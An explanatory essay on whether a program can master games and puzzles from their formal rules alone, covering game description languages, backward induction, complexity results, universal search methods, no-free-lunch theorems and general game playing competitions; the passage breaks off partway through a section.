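# Can a general problem solver be built from the formal rules of a game or puzzle alone, without sensory data?

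## What does it mean to solve a game from its rules alone?

The complete rules of chess determine every legal move and every result, so a program could in principle work out how to play well without watching a single game. The same is true of Go, poker and Rubik's cube. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a sceptic about the dangers of advanced AI, asked why there was still no learning algorithm "teaching itself chess intelligence starting with nothing but the rules". He raised the question in an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, in which he doubted that an AI able to improve its own design would grow more capable at an accelerating rate (an "intelligence explosion").

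Chess is a favourable case for a self-taught machine because its rules fit on a page or two and nobody has to discover them by experiment. A commenter on the essay later wrote that such a program now existed, depending on what one means by "teach itself", since its makers had given it only the rules and a way to play against itself.

The ambition to build a general problem solver is older than Kruel's question. In 1957 Allen Newell and colleagues built a program called General Problem Solver, and its name led people to expect a machine that could handle every kind of problem. Allis (1994) wrote in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* that more than three decades later AI had produced nothing close to that.

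### What a specification contains

A specification is a complete formal statement of a game or puzzle. It has to cover the starting position, the legal moves, the effects of each move, what each player sees, when the game ends and who wins. Thielscher (2009), in *New Trends in General Game Playing*, gives the mathematical version: a set of players, a set of states and a set of moves, plus

- a relation that picks out which moves are legal for which player in which state,
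- an update function that takes the present state and everybody's moves and returns the next state,
- an initial state, a set of terminal states, and a relation that assigns each player a score.

Thielscher's list omits what each player sees because it is for games in which everyone sees everything. The rules of card games must also include this information.

One could, in theory, write a game down by listing all its states. Nine squares with three possible contents each give tic-tac-toe 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, which is tedious but feasible. Chess has about 10⁴⁶ legal positions by Thielscher's figure, and nobody will ever write that list. The Game Description Language (GDL), the logic language in which general game playing competitions state their rules, avoids the problem by describing a position through its features, such as "the top left square is blank", and then giving rules about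 features. (General game playing is the research field that builds programs which receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and then play it.) Three rules of tic-tac-toe look roughly like this:

| Rule in GDL style | In plain words |
|---|---|
| `legal(P, mark(X,Y)) <= true(cell(X,Y,blank)) and true(control(P))` | Player P may mark a square if the square is empty and it is P's turn. |
| `next(cell(X,Y,x)) <= does(xplayer, mark(X,Y))` | If the x player marks a square, that square holds an x in the next position. |
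| `goal(xplayer, 100) <= line(x)` | The x player gets the full 100 points for a line of x's. |

The rest of the description is similar, and the whole game takes up three slides of Thielscher's tutorial. Some of the rules cover details that rulebooks written for people leave out. For example, one rule exists only to keep the unmarked squares as they were. None of the rules gives advice, such as that the centre is a good first move.

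Thielscher calls GDL "completely knowledge-free", meaning that a word like `cell` or `control` has no content beyond the rules in which it appears. People who write GDL descriptions often scramble the names to make this plain. In Thielscher's example, `control`, which marks whose turn it is, becomes `fiets`, Dutch for bicycle. Scrambling removes most of the clues for a human reader who knows tic-tac-toe but does not affect a program that works purely by logic.

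### Search and learning

Chess, Go and tic-tac-toe are games of perfect information because every player sees the whole position. Poker is not, since the opponents' cards are hidden. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) classifies a puzzle as a game for one player.

A program that has the rules can try out moves on its own copy of the board. Tree search means choosing a move by examining the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means examining 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, lines of play. Since the program can't search to the end of the game, it stops early and applies a heuristic, a quick estimate of how good a position is (or, in a puzzle, how far it is from a solution). Counting pieces is the classic heuristic in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in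 1997, combined search with heuristics and evaluated 200 million positions per second.

People usually write the heuristic, but sometimes a program can derive one from the rules. Thielscher takes the winning condition of tic-tac-toe, writes out all the lines that satisfy it, and counts how many of them a first mark would advance. A mark in the centre advances four lines, one in a corner advances three, and one in the middle of an edge advances two. A preference for the centre therefore follows from the rules, though it isn't stated in them.

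A program can also learn a heuristic. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training changes the weights gradually until the outputs fit a set of examples. In self-play, the program generates the examples by playing against itself. Gerald Tesauro's 1992 backgammon program, TD-Gammon, learned this way, starting with random weights, so its first games were random too.

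*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) illustrates what search contributes. A language model received the rules of a game and had to write every weight of a network that would play it, with no training data and no search. The networks were exact on games such as Nim, where a calculation on the current position gives the right move. In two chess endgames, they found the one-move tactic in 84.9 and 100 per cent of cases but succeeded in only 0.57 and 9.13 per cent of full games against an opponent. A player with the same heuristic plus a search two moves deep (one by each side) beat the networks every time.

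### Four things a program may start with

The phrase "from the rules alone" is easy to use loosely. A game-playing program can draw on four quite different inputs:

- the rules, as a specification or as code that applies one;
- records of human play, such as expert games and opening books;
- sensory data, meaning observations of a world whose rules the observer does not have, such as the screen of an unfamiliar video game;
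- knowledge that its builders put into the design.

A solver that works from the rules alone can't use records of human play, because they contain the results of other people's thinking about the game. Three grandmasters supplied Deep Blue's opening library, and its engineers tuned its evaluation on a database of master games. When Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues computed the outcome of perfect play in checkers in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), they guided their search with one "best" line from the human literature. This saved work, but the proof did not depend on it.

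Sensory data is excluded because the question is how far a program can get without observing anything. A program that learns from a screen must find out how the game works as well as how to play it. Self-play is allowed because, although the program learns from millions of games as if from data, it computes those games from the rules and needs no outside input.

Builders' knowledge is much harder to exclude, since every program contains some. Two programs older than Kruel's essay show the difficulty. In 2009 a chess program called Meep learned by self-play from random weights and beat human international masters in 13 of 15 games. This doesn't quite answer Kruel, because Meep scored positions on handcrafted features. People chose what to measure in a position, and the program learned only how much weight to give each feature. TD-Gammon reached the level of an intermediate human player with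 only the raw board as input, and became world-class after Tesauro added handcrafted heuristics and a simple search.

The best-known attempt to master games from their rules alone is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes it as having "no domain knowledge except the game rules". The paper also lists what the researchers supplied. They arranged the network's inputs and outputs as grids to match the board, scaled the random exploration in training to the typical number of legal moves, and cut off chess and shogi games that ran far beyond the usual length. These choices contain no strategy, whereas Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program of the time, used much hand-written strategic knowledge,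 including piece values, pawn structure, king safety and the worth of a pair of bishops. However, people at DeepMind still had to encode features specific to each game, such as castling in chess and captured pieces in shogi.

A solver can reasonably be called general if nobody has to do new work for each game. Thielscher's definition of a general game player includes this condition, since the system must take formal descriptions of arbitrary games and learn to play them well "without human intervention". A general solver is then one program that accepts any specification in a stated class and tries to play or solve it well, while a specialised solver is one that people design or tune for a single game or puzzle. AlphaZero falls in between because it uses the same learning method for chess, shogi and Go but a hand-made encoding for each.

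The test lets builders put in as much general knowledge about games as they like, provided they do so before they see the game. That seems right for judging generality, but it makes any claim that the machine did everything itself look stronger than it is. Garrido Merchán's networks used no training data, but the language model that wrote them had learned from human text, which presumably includes a good deal about Nim and chess endgames. It is therefore doubtful that the language model worked from the rules alone.

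### What counts as a match

The claim that a general solver given only a specification "matches" a specialised solver could mean that the general solver plays perfectly, that it beats all humans, or that it is as strong as the specialised program when both have the same time and hardware.

Perfect play has an exact definition for two-player games of perfect information without chance. Let v(s) be the value of position s for the player to move, under best play by both sides: +1 for a forced win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a forced loss. Let σ(s) be the move that a strategy picks in s, and T(s, σ(s)) the position that results. Garrido Merchán writes the condition for a perfect strategy as

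−v(T(s, σ(s))) = v(s) for every position s in which the player is to move.

The minus sign is there because it is now the opponent's turn, so the new value is measured from the opponent's point of view. The equation requires that no move lose value for the player who makes it.

Checking a program against this standard requires knowing the values, which can be known to different degrees. Müller traces the terms for these degrees to Allis's thesis in a talk, *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (2023).

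Researchers call a game ultra-weakly solved when they have proved its outcome under perfect play but have no strategy that achieves it. Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, is ultra-weakly solved on large boards. The first player can force a win, but nobody knows how. Hex cannot end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. If it were the second player, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use the same strategy, because an extra stone never hurts its owner. Both players could then force a win, which is impossible.

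A weakly solved game also has a known strategy that secures the result from the starting position. Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, in 2007 after an effort that began in 1989. The result is a draw, and their program never loses. However, it may miss a win after an opponent's mistake, because the stored proof does not necessarily contain the winning reply. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) weakly solved Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions and is also a draw.

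A game, such as the board game awari, is strongly solved when the value of every position that can arise is known. The idea also applies to puzzles with chance. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) covers a small version of the number puzzle 2048, where a position's value is an average over random events. For games with hidden cards, researchers instead look for strategies close to an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own.

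Playing a game better than any human is much easier than playing it perfectly. The Othello program Logistello beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997, but nobody solved the game until 2023. Chess programs have long been far stronger than any human, and chess remains unsolved.

A match with equal time and hardware seems the fairest way to compare two programs' strength, but it is the hardest to arrange. AlphaZero played Stockfish 100 games at one minute per move and lost none. But AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips for neural networks, while Stockfish ran on 64 ordinary processor threads, and there is no agreed way to equate the two. Equal time per move also doesn't account for the preparation before the match, which was a very large amount of self-play for AlphaZero and decades of human refinement of chess programs for Stockfish.

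### Three separate claims

People who cite AlphaZero in arguments about AI often conflate three claims. The first is that the rules suffice in principle, because they already determine what good play is. This is a mathematical claim, and it would hold even if computing good play took longer than the age of the universe.

Another claim is that a practical general solver can match specialised ones. Only experiments can settle that, and the answer may well differ between Go and poker, or between superhuman and perfect play.

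The last claim is that success in games is evidence about a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within something like days to months. This is difficult to support because an AI isn't given formal rules that describe a chip factory or a suspicious investor. Kruel also relied on this point, arguing that real-world skill depends on slow feedback from the environment.

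## Do the rules already contain the answer?

In a finite game of perfect information, the rules determine a unique value for every position. A simple procedure can compute these values, but it can take too long to be practical.

### Backward induction

The procedure, backward induction, starts from the positions where the game is over and works back to the beginning. The rules supply the values of the final positions: +1, 0 or −1 for the player whose turn it would be. Next come the positions in which every legal move ends the game. The player to move can look up the result of each move and pick the best, so these positions now have values too. After that one can value the positions that lead only to those, and so on. With T(s, m) again standing for the position after move m, the rule at every step is

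v(s) = the largest value of −v(T(s, m)) over all legal moves m.

Every position gets a value. If one did not, at least one position reachable from it in one move would also have no value, and the same would be true of that position. Following this chain would produce a game that never ends, which is impossible in a finite game. Claude Shannon described the procedure for chess in 1950 and relied on the fifty-move drawing rule to guarantee an ending. A position has to include everything the rules refer to, so in chess it covers castling rights and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, as well as the pieces on the board.

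The procedure can handle dice by averaging over the possible rolls. Hidden cards are an obstacle because a poker player doesn't know which position she is in, and must choose one action for all the positions that look alike to her.

A program that performs backward induction on any specification of this kind needs only a few dozen lines of code. It is a general solver that plays perfectly without sensory data. But it is useless for most of the games people play, as a children's game shows.

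### A game with a shortcut

Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A general solver fills in a table from the left:

| Counters left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses |

With no counters left, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last one. With one, two or three, the player takes them all and wins. With four, every move leaves the opponent one, two or three, so the player loses. The result for each larger number depends on the results for the three numbers below it.

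A specialised solver only checks whether the pile is a multiple of four. If it isn't, the solver takes the remainder, leaving a multiple of four. Whenever the opponent takes k counters, the solver takes 4 − k, so the pile shrinks by four each round until the opponent has no counters left to take.

If the pile holds 10¹⁰⁰ counters, the specification hardly grows, because the number has only 101 digits, but the table needs 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A computer that filled in a billion billion entries per second would need 10⁸² seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The observable universe also has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in which to store the table. The specialised solver checks only the last two digits, which determine whether a number is a multiple of four. They are 00, so it reports that the player to move loses.

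A general solver can avoid the extra factor of 10¹⁰⁰ by checking whether its table repeats. Each entry depends only on the previous three. Three entries with two possible values each can form only eight combinations, so some combination must recur, and from then on the table repeats forever. Here the three wins at 1, 2 and 3 recur at 5, 6 and 7, so the solver could stop after a handful of entries and have a proof for every pile. The check is knowledge about a kind of game, which a builder could put in before hearing of this one. Whether a general solver can keep up with a specialised one thus depends on whether the game has a shortcut and whether a general method can find it.

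### How large the tables get

Nobody knows a shortcut like "multiple of four" for the well-known board games, and their tables are enormous.

| Game or puzzle | Positions | What researchers have established |
|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 20 moves suffice from any position (2010) |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | Weakly solved: a draw (2007) |
| Chess | about 5 × 10⁴⁴ | Unsolved, except for endings with up to seven pieces |
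| Go (19 × 19 board) | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | Unsolved |

The chess figure is a 2021 estimate, somewhat below the 10⁴⁶ that Thielscher used. Backward induction has solved the endings with up to seven pieces. The resulting tables take up 18.4 terabytes compressed and include a position in which White can force checkmate in 549 moves, ignoring the fifty-move rule. That win follows from the rules, even though no human could find it.

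Counting positions overstates the work needed to weakly solve a game. To prove that one side can secure a result, a program needs only one good move for that side in each position, though it must deal with every reply by the opponent. If it always tries the right move first, it examines roughly the square root of the total number of lines. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible chess games, so even then the program would have to examine roughly 10⁶⁰ lines.

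### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theorists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. To apply this to a game with a fixed board, they generalise the game to boards of any size. Generalised chess, for example, uses an n × n board, with more pieces as n rises. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position of generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete. J. M. Robson proved the same in 1983 for generalised Go under the Japanese ko rule, which forbids a player from immediately recapturing a stone if that would restore the previous position.

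EXPTIME is the class of problems that some program can solve in exponential time, meaning that the number of steps is at most 2 raised to a polynomial in the size of the input. A problem is complete for this class if it belongs to the class and a program can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. Generalised chess is complete for EXPTIME, so it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Theorists have proved that some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time solution, so generalised chess has none either. Unlike many claims about hard problems, this result doesn't depend on the open question of whether P equals NP.

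This rules out a fast, perfect method that works on boards of every size, the way the multiple-of-four rule works on piles of every size. It doesn't apply directly to the 8 × 8 board, which has a finite number of positions, so in principle the answer to any question about it could be looked up in one table in a fixed time. The theorem would still hold if someone found a neat trick for that one board. Similarly, generalised tic-tac-toe, with any board size and any length of line, is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, yet children master the 3 × 3 version.

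The results also concern arbitrary positions, including ones that would never come up in a game. Deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete, but the short argument in the previous section shows that the first player wins from an empty board of any size.

Some critics of AI risk conclude from such theorems that AI must remain weak because the computation it needs grows so steeply. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, replies that this argument depends on many questionable premises and neglects constant factors, additional resources, and the possibility that a small advantage in intelligence brings a large advantage in results. The reply seems right for games, because the theorems concern perfect play on ever larger boards, and a program can beat a world champion without playing perfectly.

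### Searching for the specialised solver

If a fast specialised solver exists, a general program could try to find it. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way of doing so that is, in one sense, the best possible. It applies to any problem for which a checker can tell whether a proposed answer is correct. Here are the steps, in the form given by Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*:

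1. Write all possible programs in binary code and assign a program of length l bits the share 2⁻ˡ of the available time. A 3-bit program gets one eighth and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. (The code has to be one in which no program is the beginning of another, so that the shares add up to no more than one.)
2. Set a total time budget, T, of one step.
3. Run each program for its share of T and pass any output to the checker.
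4. If the checker accepts an output, stop.
5. Otherwise double T and return to step 3.

Suppose that A is the best specialised solver for the problem, with a length of l(A) bits, and that it needs time T_A(x) to solve the instance x, checking included. The search gives A the fraction 2⁻ˡ⁽ᴬ⁾ of its time. A will therefore have finished once the total reaches 2ˡ⁽ᴬ⁾ times what A needs alone. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, write the bound for the universal solver U as

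T_U(x) ≤ 2ˡ⁽ᴬ⁾ × T_A(x),

which leaves out a small extra factor for the restarts. The slowdown depends on the length of A and is the same for small and large instances. The person running the search doesn't need to know A, or even that it exists.

The factor can be enormous. If A is 100 bits long, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, so a problem that A solves in a microsecond would take the universal solver about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. If experience with earlier problems made it possible to describe A in 20 bits, the factor would drop to about 10⁶ and the same problem would take a second. A hundred bits is only about twelve characters of text, and useful programs are usually much longer. Schmidhuber quotes Levin himself making the point that 2⁵⁰⁰ is, for practical purposes, infinite.

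The bound also shows when a blind search over programs could help with chess. Full backward induction has to evaluate about 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions, or roughly 2¹⁴⁸. Levin's search could improve on it only if a fast, perfect chess program could be written in fewer than about 150 bits, given the rules. Nobody has proved that such a program is impossible, but it would be astonishing if one existed.

Answers are also harder to check in chess. A program can verify a proposed solution to a Rubik's cube by making the moves and testing whether the cube is solved, but it has no comparably quick way to verify that a chess move is best, because that depends on the values of the positions that follow.

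Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to do without the checker. In the gloss of *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), a problem is well-defined if one can formally prove its solutions correct and prove time limits for them that are quick to compute. Hutter's algorithm starts from any correct specification of the answer, however slow. For a game, backward induction would serve. Three processes then share the computer:

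- One process, with 10 per cent of the time, works through all proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program p always gives the same answer as the specification and finishes within some time limit.
- Another 10 per cent goes to computing what those limits are for the input at hand.
- The remaining 80 per cent goes to running whichever of these programs currently has the lowest limit, with a switch whenever a better one turns up.

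Let t_p(x) be the proven time limit of program p on input x. Hutter shows that for every p with such a proof, the whole algorithm takes at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (the time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p.

So the general algorithm is only five times slower than the fastest provably correct program, plus some extra terms. Levin's huge multiplier on the running time is gone, but the constants in the extra terms are huge instead. The constant c_p is about 40 × 2ˡ⁺¹ × l², where l is now the length of the proof in bits, because the algorithm must go through all shorter proofs before it reaches the right one. For a 100-bit proof, this comes to about 10³⁶ steps. The constant d_p also grows exponentially, although it multiplies a computing time that is usually small. Hutter calls his bounds on both constants "tremendous".

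The counter game shows how strange the guarantee is. Given the table-filling program as its specification, Hutter's algorithm would eventually find a proof of the multiple-of-four rule, and the time this takes doesn't depend on the size of the pile. For a pile of 10¹⁰⁰, it would beat the table only if the proof were shorter than about 300 bits, or 40 characters, which is hardly plausible. For a pile whose size has a million digits, it would be far faster than the table even if the proof took up about 400 kilobytes, though neither program would finish within the lifetime of the stars. On the 8 × 8 chessboard, the guarantee means almost nothing, because the number of possible inputs is finite and the constant in the algorithm's running time may well exceed the time needed to solve them all.

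Schmidhuber describes both methods, taken at face value, as academic exercises. His own Optimal Ordered Problem Solver tries to reduce the constants by using earlier solutions. On a new problem, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful program and the other half on fresh ones. The solver has to find only the new part if the old solution helps, and wastes only half its time if it doesn't. Programs can also copy and edit stored solutions and change the probabilities that guide the rest of the search.

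Schmidhuber first had his solver learn to write k ones followed by k twos, for any k up to 30. This took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. He then gave it the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Thirty discs require 2³⁰ − 1 moves, more than a billion. Within a few more days, the solver found a program that handles every stack of up to 30 discs. Reusing what it had found for the ones and twos sped up the search by a factor of 1,000, equivalent to having about ten fewer bits of program to find.

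Here a very general search did find a specialised solver. However, people chose the order of the tasks, and the first task introduced recursion, which the second one needs. They also supplied a programming language with ready-made instructions for recursive functions and for the domain. Good choices of this kind save many bits, and it makes no difference to the search whether they come from the builders or from earlier solutions.

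### What past data is worth

Achille and Soatto, two researchers at Amazon Web Services, turn this observation into a theorem. Consider a solver that guesses its way towards an answer, and let h be a successful sequence of steps. If the solver tries h with probability ν(h), then h has a code length of ℓ(h) = −log₂ ν(h) bits: likely sequences have short codes. With T(h) as the number of steps in h, the time to find it is

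τ = 2^ℓ(h) × T(h).

Now train the solver on past data D. If the data makes h more likely, its code length falls to ℓ(h | D). The number of steps in h stays the same, so the speed-up is 2 to the power ℓ(h) − ℓ(h | D). That difference measures how much the data reveals about the solution, and Achille and Soatto call it the algorithmic mutual information between the two. The theorem is therefore

log₂(speed-up) = information shared by the past data and the solution.

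In the earlier example, experience cut the description from 100 bits to 20. The 80 bits of shared information make the search 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, times faster. A good hint works the same way, so ten relevant bits make the search about a thousand times faster. Naming a useful theorem also speeds up the search, since a mathematician who knows the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can invoke it in one step instead of rediscovering it.

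Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the proof takes one line of algebra once the definitions are in place. Most of their effort goes into showing that τ is the right measure of time for a system that works by guessing. The theorem's value lies in its interpretation. A universal solver with a checker will eventually find the right answer whatever it has learned, so data only reduces the time it needs. Similarly, someone who had never studied mathematics could prove any provable theorem by going through all possible proofs.

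Learning from past problems can save only a limited amount of time. If one process generates both the past problems and the new one, the past problems can only provide information about that process, so the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the length of the shortest program that describes it. Achille and Soatto infer that learning helps most when the source of the problems is complicated, contrary to the common intuition that simple worlds are the easiest to learn from. The limit doesn't appear to be low for human writing, because the information that one stretch of text provides about the next keeps growing with length, roughly as length to the power 0.8.

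All this assumes a checker that can score any proposed answer. Achille and Soatto acknowledge this restriction and say that most real problems also involve learning from data what counts as a good answer. Puzzles meet the assumption fully. Chess meets it only in part, because the rules determine the result of a finished game but not the quality of each move, and a win against a weak opponent is poor evidence that the moves were good. Outside games, the only way to check a new drug or chip design is often to test it in the real world.

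### The no-free-lunch objection

A well-known group of results seems to rule out a universal solver. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that any two search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. If that applied to games, a general solver could do better on one game only by doing worse on another.

The theorems assume that the searcher looks for a good point in a finite set and learns about a point only by testing it. It never tests the same point twice, and its effort is the number of tests it runs. Most importantly, the average gives equal weight to every possible way of assigning values to the points.

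To illustrate the last assumption, suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, and all eight possible arrangements are equally likely. If you open the first box and find a prize, four arrangements remain, and the second box contains a prize in two of them. Finding the first prize therefore doesn't help you decide where to look next. The same would be true with a million boxes, so no search strategy can do well.

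Games differ from this because a page or two of rules determines the value of every position. If a game has 10⁴⁴ positions, each either a win or not, there are 2 to the power 10⁴⁴ possible tables of values. Rulebooks of up to 100,000 bits, which is generous for chess, can describe at most about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. The games people can write down are therefore a tiny fraction of what the theorems average over, and it would be odd to judge a solver by its performance on the rest. A solver that has the rules can also do more than test points one at a time. It can use backward induction, which works out a position's value from the values of the positions one move later. This would not work if all assignments of values were equally likely, because the values would then be unrelated.

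Self-play weakens the objection further. In 2005 Wolpert and Macready showed that their result fails when players in a pool train against each other to produce a champion. Some methods of choosing the champion then do better than others, even averaged over all problems.

Levin's bound is consistent with the theorems. Suppose an answer is hidden at random among N candidates. The shortest program that finds it essentially just prints it, and specifying one of N candidates takes log₂ N bits. Levin's factor is then 2 to the power log₂ N, which is N. So on a problem without structure, the universal solver does no better than trying the candidates one by one, as the theorems require. The objection is still right that no solver is fast at everything, and that a solver with good general assumptions about games will be slow on "games" that violate them.

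### Can computing add information?

Another objection comes from information theory. The rules of chess are short, so a program that starts with only those rules would seem to have very little information, however long it runs. If skill requires more information than that, the rest must come from outside the program.

The mathematics behind the objection is sound. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If f is a deterministic process, then K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c for some constant c, so processing x can add at most the complexity of the process itself, plus a constant. Similarly, a deterministic transformation can't increase Claude Shannon's entropy, which measures how unpredictable a random source is.

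Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, discussed a version of the objection about self-improving AI in his 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. According to this version, an AI needs a rich stream of sensory data to become more intelligent, because a closed system can't raise its own Kolmogorov complexity. Yudkowsky accepts the premise about complexity. If a program simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints out the winner, the winner is no more complex in this sense than the program that specified the tournament, however intricate its biology.

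He denies that this kind of complexity has much to do with ability. Random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, yet a mind that absorbed random bits would become more complex without getting any better at mathematics. By contrast, a few hundred bits of physical law might produce a universe full of civilisations. It is also unclear what the senses could contribute to mathematics, since a closed system with unlimited memory could write out every experience it might have and its own reaction to each. Observation does help a system find out where in the universe it is, but a game specification already settles the corresponding question of which game is being played, so the remaining problem is mathematical.

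Yudkowsky concedes one limit, which is that no closed system can work out, for every program, whether it eventually halts. He adds that open systems are hardly better off, since the world would have to supply true answers that the system would have to trust without being able to verify. This limit doesn't apply to finite games.

The weak point of his reply is the unlimited memory, since any actual program has a fixed budget. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether computing can give such a program something it lacked. One of its opening examples is AlphaZero, where a short program and the rules of chess produced a network with megabytes of learned weights. By classical measures of information, the network contains almost nothing new. The paper attributes this result to the measures' assumption that the observer can compute without limit. For such an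 observer, a description of AlphaZero's training is equivalent to the result of running it for thousands of hours.

Their alternative measures information relative to an observer with a time limit T. Suppose you want to send someone some data X as briefly as possible. You can first send a program P that captures the patterns, and then the details that P fails to predict. Among all programs that run within T, let P* be the one that minimises the expected total length,

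|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, the structure that this observer can extract. The second term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to the observer. A string of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A simple repeating pattern has little of either.

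With these definitions, a deterministic process can add information. Finzi and colleagues prove this for pseudorandom generators, functions that stretch a short random seed of k bits into a string of n bits that no reasonably fast program can tell from true randomness. The output contains k bits by Shannon's measure, the same as the seed, but its time-bounded entropy is almost n − k bits higher than the seed's. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which cryptography also depends on but nobody has proved.

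However, the generator's output is useless to a game player because it is noise without structure. The theoretical result on structure is much weaker. Under a similar cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that some data sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. They note that this is far less than natural data seems to contain.

Finzi and colleagues' main evidence about structure comes from experiments with cellular automata. In these, each cell in a row is on or off, and a fixed rule updates it from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules, whose programs were almost identical in size, for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 produced simple periodic patterns, which the models learned at once. The models made no progress on rule 30,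 so its output was pure noise to them. On rule 54 they kept improving as training went on, and the estimated epiplexity was high. A few lines of code had produced something that took a great deal of learning to predict. The epiplexity estimates depend on the neural networks used as observers, because nobody can search through all programs for the true P*.

This also explains why a chess program needs strategic knowledge. A player with unlimited time wouldn't need piece values or pawn structure, since it could find the best move by backward induction. A limited player needs such concepts because they stand in for calculations that it can't carry out. Like the preference for the centre in tic-tac-toe, they follow from the rules, but a person or program has to work them out before a player can use them.

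It also follows that self-play games can be valuable training data. Achille and Soatto's theorem holds for the code lengths of an actual, limited solver, and training on self-play can shorten those a great deal. In its idealised form, the theorem uses Kolmogorov's measure instead. By that measure, the games contain nothing that a solver with the rules lacks, apart from the random numbers used to vary the play, so they should bring no speed-up.

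Epiplexity measures the amount of structure in data, and a high value doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for a given task. It can also vary with how the data is presented. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of human chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. Both formats contained the same games and the same amount of information by Shannon's measure. The second format was harder for the models to predict, but they extracted more structure from it, probably because they had to work out how the position could have arisen. The difference disappeared when little computing power was available.

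## How well do programs play that read the rules when the game starts?

Levin's and Hutter's universal methods come with guarantees but take too long to run in practice. General game playing programs, by contrast, must work within a time limit. In a competition that researchers at Stanford University founded in 2005, each program received the rules of an unfamiliar game and had a few minutes to prepare before its first move. After the first year, no human beat the winning program in the demonstration matches that followed the finals. At chess or Go, however, these programs played much worse than specialised ones.

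### From General Problem Solver to the Stanford competition

Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, described General Problem Solver, a program they had built with J. C. Shaw. Using means-ends analysis, it compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked in a table for an action that reduces that kind of difference. If the action was not yet possible, making it possible became a new goal. In the Towers of Hanoi, the most important difference is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. That disc cannot move while smaller discs lie on top of it, so the next goal is to clear them away.

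The program's search procedure was general, but someone had to supply the table for each new kind of problem. *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a page from the University of Texas at Austin, describes the program as able to solve problems in a new area if it had specific knowledge of that area. Larger problems also produced more combinations than the computer could handle.

In 1968 Jacques Pitrat narrowed the aim from solving problems to playing games, with a program that could in theory play any chess-like game within a simple set of rule variations. In 1992 Barney Pell proposed testing players on new chess-like games generated by a program, so that nobody could tune a player to a game in advance. Pell's own player, Metagamer, played several of them without human help. Zillions of Games, a commercial program from 1998, accepted rules written in its own language. It derived a heuristic from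 the mobility of the pieces, the structure of the board and the goal of the game, then searched much as chess programs do.

The Stanford competition dropped the restriction to chess-like games. Its language, GDL, can express any finite game of perfect information without chance, for any number of players. In *The International General Game Playing Competition*, Genesereth and Björnsson report 10 to 15 entries a year. The preliminary rounds included puzzles and games for several players, while the finals were matches between two programs. Many of the games were variants that no entrant could have prepared for, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. The organisers repeatedly considered renaming the event "General Problem Solving", but the old name was already established.

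### From the rules file to the first move

A match begins with a message that contains the GDL description, the program's role (White, say) and two time limits. The start clock runs until play begins, and the play clock limits each move. IEEE Spectrum reported that in early 2015 the start clock was five or ten minutes and the play clock was one minute.

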